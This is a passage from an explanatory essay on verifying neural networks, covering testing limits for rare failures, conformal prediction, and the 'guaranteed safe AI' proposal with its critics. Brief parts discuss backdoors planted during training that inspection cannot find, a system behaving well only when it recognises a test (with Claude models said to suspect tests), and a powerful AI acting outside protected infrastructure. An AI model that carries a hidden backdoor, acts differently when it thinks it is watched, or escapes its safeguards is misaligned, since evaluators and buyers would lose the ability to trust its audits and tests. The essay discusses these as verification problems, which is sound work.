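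The running time usually depends on how many ReLU units could be either zero or positive somewhere in the region, since each one can double the number of cases. Bournez and colleagues suggest that complexity theorists should study this number instead of a network's width or depth. They also expect, but haven't proved, that looped networks are easier if they never move two inputs further apart, because imitating a Turing machine requires multiplying by 4 at each move along the tape.

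Training of this kind usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and it helps only with properties we can already state. But it could shift the work of verification from the regulator to the company. A regulator can't count on being able to verify whatever network a company submits, but it could require the company to design one that comes with a proof.

### Behaviour that somebody has hidden

Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant some behaviours that no efficient inspection of the finished network will find.

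This result concerns deliberate concealment. It gives no reason to think that accidental shortcuts are equally well hidden, and an honest developer's network may be no harder to audit because of it. But if a buyer doesn't trust the supplier, a clean audit of the weights isn't enough. The buyer also needs evidence about how the supplier trained the network.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

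Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system handles 3,000 cases without an error, its failure rate is probably no more than 1 in 1,000, which is good enough for many purposes.

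Testing isn't good enough for the most critical aircraft software, where a common target is one failure per billion hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli pointed out that showing a system meets this target would require about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 342 years. If the system failed and its developers fixed it, they would have a new system and would have to start counting again.

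Butler and Finelli also considered a popular way around the problem, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote. Three mediocre programs could make an excellent system if they failed independently, but confirming independence for such rare failures would take just as much testing. Independence is especially doubtful for neural networks, because several networks trained on the same chest X-rays could easily learn the same hospital marker and then all be wrong about the same patient.

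A language model can be tested much faster than an aircraft, but it also has many more chances to fail. If a model passes 10,000 test prompts without a serious failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still allow up to 30,000 serious failures daily. The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones, and people who want the model to misbehave will look for prompts that don't.

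None of this limits what a proof can establish, because a proof doesn't rely on trials.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to get a statistical guarantee about individual answers without knowing anything about the network. Instead of a single label, the system gives a set of labels that probably includes the right one. For a 95% guarantee, it might work like this:

1. Collect 99 labelled examples that played no part in training.
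2. For each one, calculate a score for how badly the network did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new input, score every possible label in the same way and return all those at or below the cut-off.

The guarantee follows from counting. With the right label's score on the new input added to the other 99, there are 100 scores. If the new example is no different in kind from the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank, so there is at least a 95% chance that it is among the lowest 95, in which case the set includes the right label. This holds for a network of any size, even a bad one, but a bad network will give large sets. A set that contains both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" always includes the right label, but it doesn't help with the diagnosis.

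The guarantee requires the 100 examples to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption is slightly weaker than independent random draws, but a distribution shift still violates it. For example, the guarantee no longer holds if the 99 X-rays come from a hospital in New York and a hospital in Indiana uses the system.

The 95% is also an average, so the system could still be wrong about most patients in a small group. The bounds from learning theory have the same limitation.

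Kaulen and colleagues report that the probabilistic method in the verifier NNV is based on conformal prediction. Its result applies to most inputs drawn at random from the region being checked, so a single altered picture could still fool the network, and an attacker wouldn't choose that picture at random.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to go further and prove that an AI system will have acceptable effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what its developers are unsure about. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be quantitative, for example that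 the risk of some harm stays below a set limit.

Advocates of safety proofs for AI point to the weaknesses of testing. Advanced AI systems will have adversaries, human or artificial, who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. A system might also behave well only when it recognises a test, a realistic worry because Claude models have often shown signs of suspecting one. A proof doesn't depend on which inputs the testers thought of or whether the system believes it is being tested. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a bolder case, arguing that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

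Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* gives a small example of how a proof could apply to something a network has learned. A network learned to add numbers, an automatic method extracted its algorithm as a Python program, and the researchers used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly. This combination of interpretability and proof is attractive, but the theorem is about the Python program. To benefit from it, people must either use that program in place of the network or prove that the two always agree. Tegmark calls it a toy example, but he thinks it supports a ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the rules for selling medicines.

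Critics reply that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has an adequate symbolic description of the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered errors in the design, but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. Similarly, engineers verify parts of the software in self-driving cars but can't prove that a car will never crash.

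Biology is harder still. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, the world model would have to predict its effects on the human body. In 2022, one of the most detailed simulations of life covered 20 minutes in a single, very simple cell, and a person has about 36 trillion cells.

One of supporters' two main answers is that the laws of physics for everyday conditions are already known, and that engineers have good formal models of materials, fluids and circuits. That is true, but engineers mostly don't derive those models from the basic laws. They rely on measurements and add safety margins for whatever the models leave out, so they know where the models work from experience rather than proof.

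A better answer is that people can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify existing ones. Supporters apply this mainly to infrastructure, such as software without security holes and chips that run an AI system only under set conditions. These are precise properties of things that people build. The approach is more limited when the property concerns somebody else's system. An engineer can prove that a program never overflows its own memory, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require an exact description of that database, including its bugs. A powerful AI system might also find ways to act outside the protected infrastructure.

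In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as part of a varied portfolio of safety research, but thinks that many papers "substantially over-claim".

### What cheap proofs change

In 2024, one reason to doubt the plan for verified infrastructure was that few engineers used formal methods, because the proofs took so much work. Supporters correctly expected AI to change that soon. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries and the proofs about Signal's compiled code make the plan much more realistic than it was then. Exact arithmetic also matters in such work. Manino and colleagues recall that a number-conversion error once destroyed a $370 million rocket, and a proof about the code itself can rule out that kind of mistake.

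The examples closest to the full scheme are still small. Sirman and colleagues' system for choosing vancomycin doses has all three components, but it works because a simple formula describes the part of the world that matters, the level of the drug in the blood.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the world model more accurate or bring the specification closer to what people want. A proof assistant can't check whether a model matches the world, so people have to compare the model with observations, and the limits of testing then apply to it. If the model might be wrong once in a million hours, a proof based on it can't guarantee no more than one failure in a billion hours.

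The model doesn't have to be exact, though. If it always overestimated the concentration of vancomycin, the patient would still be safe, and engineers often build in margins for this reason. AI can also help with specifications. For example, AI agents found the faults in half of the CLEVER benchmark. For some concepts, margins and help from AI may still not be enough. Bollig remarks that if people could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog, they probably wouldn't need a neural network to recognise one.

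A language model may soon be able to write the whole vancomycin proof within minutes, but checking whether the drug follows the assumed curve in a particular group of patients will still require blood samples.
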